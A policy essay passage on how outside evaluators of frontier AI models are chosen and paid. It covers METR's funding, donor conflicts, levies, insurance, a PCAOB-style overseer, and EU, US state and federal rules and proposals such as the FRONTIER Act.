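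According to *Why donate?*, METR can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also named free model access as a conflicting incentive. METR competes with the developers for staff, so it needs more money whenever they raise salaries.

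Some developers pay their outside testers. Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The testers chose their own methods, but Google's staff rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports. Outsiders therefore have less information than under British Columbia's mining rules, where the regulator at least learns who the reviewers are.

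Governments pay for a few reviewers of their own. The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) reported that developers often give CAISI models with weakened or missing safeguards, and some agreements allow testing in classified settings. These institutes don't need a developer's money, but they can test unreleased models only if the developer agrees.

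### Donors who own shares

Some of the donors whose funding lets evaluators avoid taking developers' money have invested in developers. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz among the others. Tallinn supplies most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Both organisations are on METR's list. Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress. Any of the three may have sold or given away shares since 2021.

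*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published on the conservative site Hot Air, argues that the evaluators who would benefit from new rules belong to a network that Anthropic, its investors and its founders control. This claim is too strong, because METR has taken no funding from AI companies, and a donor who once bought shares in the company doesn't speak for it.

A donor who still owns shares in the developer has a stake in the findings. Hot Air puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion at its stock market debut. Someone who owned 0.1% of it would have shares worth $1.5 billion, and a report that knocked 1% off the price would cost that person $15 million, more than many grants to evaluators. The evaluator could work this out too, and might feel pressure to soften its findings even if the donor never made a threat.

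METR's critical reports on Anthropic give little sign that this has softened its findings. METR also has many donors, so losing one would probably hurt it less than losing access to a developer. Donors may have more influence over which evaluators exist than over what they find. If most of the money comes from a small circle of technology investors who worry about losing control of AI, evaluators who study that danger will grow, and they may all miss the same things. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest that it can't remove. Evaluators could go further and publish their donors' holdings in the companies under review.

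### Five ways to replace the developer's choice

Other people could take over the selection, the payment or both.

| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry levy | The managers of a common fund, or a regulator | All large developers, by a fixed formula | Developers gain control of the fund or lobby to shrink it |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator, from a list of qualified reviewers | The developer or a levy | The regulator goes easy on the industry, or a government uses reviews to punish a company |
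| Insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The policy covers only a tiny part of a catastrophe |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Ministers cut the budget, or developers withhold their models |
| Licensed private reviewers | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | The developer | Opinion shopping among the licensed firms |

A levy would cost developers little. If five developers with an average revenue of $10 billion a year each paid 0.1% of it, the fund would collect $50 million a year. That would cover ten audits at $5 million each, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect the most thorough kind to cost. However, the levy would probably achieve little if developers still chose their reviewers, because who chooses the reviewers seems to matter more than who pays them.

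Insurers have a better reason than most to want accurate reviews, because they lose money when a reviewer misses a fault. American insurers have inspected the steam boilers they cover since the 1860s. With frontier AI, however, the worst losses could far exceed what a policy covers. If a policy pays at most $500 million and an accident does $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 1% of the loss and will spend less on inspection than the full damage would justify. Insurance seems better suited to accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which are smaller and may happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. Brundage and colleagues say that insurers have been asking governments for permission to exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit cover.

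Government institutes and regulators could select reviewers without any commercial motive, but may have other motives. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked on evaluations with an academy that answers to China's industry ministry. A ministry that wants its country's AI companies to succeed has some reason to prefer a good result. The US Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, has much the same reason because it also promotes American business.

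### An overseer for the reviewers

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors overseen by an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. It registers the firms that audit American listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. The AI version would also be a non-profit, with standards approved by the government and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

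Companies still choose and pay their own auditors under the PCAOB, but bad audits are riskier for auditors because an inspector may later review their work. The colleges' surprise visits in Gujarat had a similar purpose. Brundage and colleagues propose adding standard contract terms to make opinion shopping harder, and they call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

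Listed companies and stockbrokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee. A company's share depends on its market value, and it can't withhold the money even if its auditor fails an inspection. The securities regulator, the SEC, approves the budget and appoints the five board members, which has made the PCAOB vulnerable to political change. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure couldn't go into the budget bill. In July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman. By early 2026 the SEC had replaced almost the entire board and cut the year's budget by about 9%, to $362 million.

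KPMG, which the PCAOB inspects, also hired people from the PCAOB who passed on confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then revised the files, and the firm paid $50 million to settle the case in 2019. Staff at an AI overseer would face the same temptation to leak, because advance knowledge of a test would be very valuable to a developer or its auditor. A cooling-off period before they could join either one would reduce the risk.

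### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest rules on outside review now in force. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but most leading developers have signed it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code requires qualified, independent outside evaluators to assess a model for systemic risk, its term for large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control. The developer picks the evaluators and must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. The Future of Life Institute lists examples of such access, including access to the model's internal activity and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their tests.

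The code excuses a developer from using an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when the developer can show that its model is as safe as one that has already passed assessment, a comparison the developer initially makes itself. The second is when it can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 working days. This second exception weakens the duty where qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer could also set deadlines so short or confidentiality terms so strict that no qualified evaluator applies, though the AI Office might not accept that as a reasonable search.

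The AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, and fine a developer that refuses. The developer wouldn't choose the reviewer and couldn't turn it away. But the Commission would use this power mainly when it lacked information or suspected a serious risk, so these evaluations wouldn't amount to regular review.

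California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires developers to publish information. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside reviewers and report how far they were involved in assessing each new frontier model, but it doesn't have to hire any. The law protects safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to deal with it, but it doesn't expressly protect those who tell an outside evaluator. New York's RAISE Act, most of which is due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the company's own proposal as going further than both laws because it would require developers to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review.

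Illinois has gone further than either state with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini in a sealed enclave, supported the bill. The law will create regular work for auditors, but it leaves room for opinion shopping because developers commission the audits themselves.

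### Promises and proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Each company undertook to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of directors to receive the reports. The directors' committee is a useful addition, since the global tailings standard gives a dam review board no such route. (Samarco's board had one, and it wasn't enough.)

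The accord is voluntary. It has no penalties, and it doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort.

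The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make outside review a legal duty. It covers developers of models above a set amount of training compute and has two main tiers, based on a company's finances over the previous three years.

- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, must hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its own safety framework. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.
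- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also keep a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier judges whether the framework and other precautions are adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally.

Under the bill, a very large developer must give the verifier any access to staff, systems and unredacted records that it asks for and reasonably needs, or face a fine of up to $1 million a day. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the department and the developer at the same time, which must describe any serious limit on the verifier's access. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours,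 and the Secretary can suspend the model's development or use.

The public would see a redacted version. The developer can remove trade secrets, among other things, but must justify the removals, and the department can review any redaction that looks too broad. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current terms don't provide for an outside body to review redactions.

The bill's weak point is that the developer picks its own verifier from the licensed firms. The bill's section on verifiers sets no minimum term and doesn't stop the developer from replacing a verifier after a harsh report. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces the idea of a market in verifiers to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It welcomes such a market because each verifier would build a track record. But New York's garages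 passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby, so a larger market could make verifiers more lenient.

The bill partly addresses this by revoking a verifier's licence if models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. A verifier that lost its licence would lose every client of this kind, so it would have a much stronger reason to speak up. But it would lose the licence only if somebody discovered the failure. The bill also removes another penalty for silence, as Montana did for its dam panels, by shielding verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they are guilty of wilful misconduct.

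The bill has sponsors from both parties and went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include compulsory testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in every frontier developer. Government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing, and the government could block a model's release or internal use.

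In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports the principles but asks who would audit the companies' risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. Developers already test their models and give some outsiders access, so a law that only required this would change little. The power to block a model would change much more if an official was willing to use it.

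| Measure | Status | Who chooses the reviewer | Is access a right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | The Commission, when it uses its power to appoint experts | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but linked to the Act | The developer | Signatories must give adequate access |
| California's SB 53 | Law | The developer, if it wants one | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, mostly from January 2027 | The developer, if it wants one | No |
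| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | The developer | Presumably, as far as the audit requires it |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not specified | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The developer; very large ones must choose a licensed verifier | Yes |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Government agencies or organisations they license would test models | Yes |

### Objections to taking the choice away from developers

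Critics of government involvement worry that officials will serve the industry or the politicians they answer to, and there are examples of both. Examiners at the New York Fed described deferring to banks, and the president left the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board with only one of its five seats filled. Secrecy would make either problem harder to spot. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that in August the White House was drafting a voluntary process for vetting models before release and had no plans to publish it.

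These are good reasons not to give one official control over everything. A law could set the levy by formula, give the people who assign reviewers staggered terms, and let reviewers publish their conclusions without the government's approval. The PCAOB shows that a secure source of income isn't enough if one agency can replace the whole board. Letting developers appoint their own reviewers doesn't avoid capture either, since the developer already has the control that critics fear a government would gain.

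Expertise is scarce, and a government may struggle to match the developers' salaries. But it would have only about five frontier laboratories to review, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes in its comments on a framework that would require CAISI to test models before release. A government team could therefore be quicker to set up than a new industry of private assessors, and perhaps more independent. It could also compare all the companies. The UK institute has shown that a government can recruit capable testers. If the team still lacked a particular skill, it could hire METR or Apollo for that part of the work, and the developer would have no say in the choice.

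Slow procedure is a more serious objection, because a review that ends after the release can't influence it. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The test's value would then depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and a review takes 30 days. The 30 reviews would take 900 days of work, so three teams could just about keep up. That seems affordable, though releases would probably come in clusters.

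Reviewers already inside the company could also start before a model is finished. The FRONTIER Act requires continuous assessment for this reason, and a verifier would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. But the Department of Commerce would first have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year after the first verifier got its licence before they had to be reviewed. At the current pace, they could replace their best models several times in that period.

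The last objection is that the leading companies are writing rules that suit themselves. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, argues that the White House accord sets out practices its signatories already follow. If Congress made it law, smaller competitors would have to set up the same practices from scratch. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

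Thresholds deal with part of this. A start-up that has spent $100 million on AI wouldn't need an auditor under the FRONTIER Act, and the department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Thresholds don't stop large companies from influencing what counts as an adequate precaution, and those companies currently have much of the relevant expertise. One test of a company's proposal is whether the company would give up the choice of reviewer. The accord contains no such commitment. Amodei's principles come closer, because the government would do the testing or license the testers, but a developer that could still choose among licensed testers would keep much of its influence.
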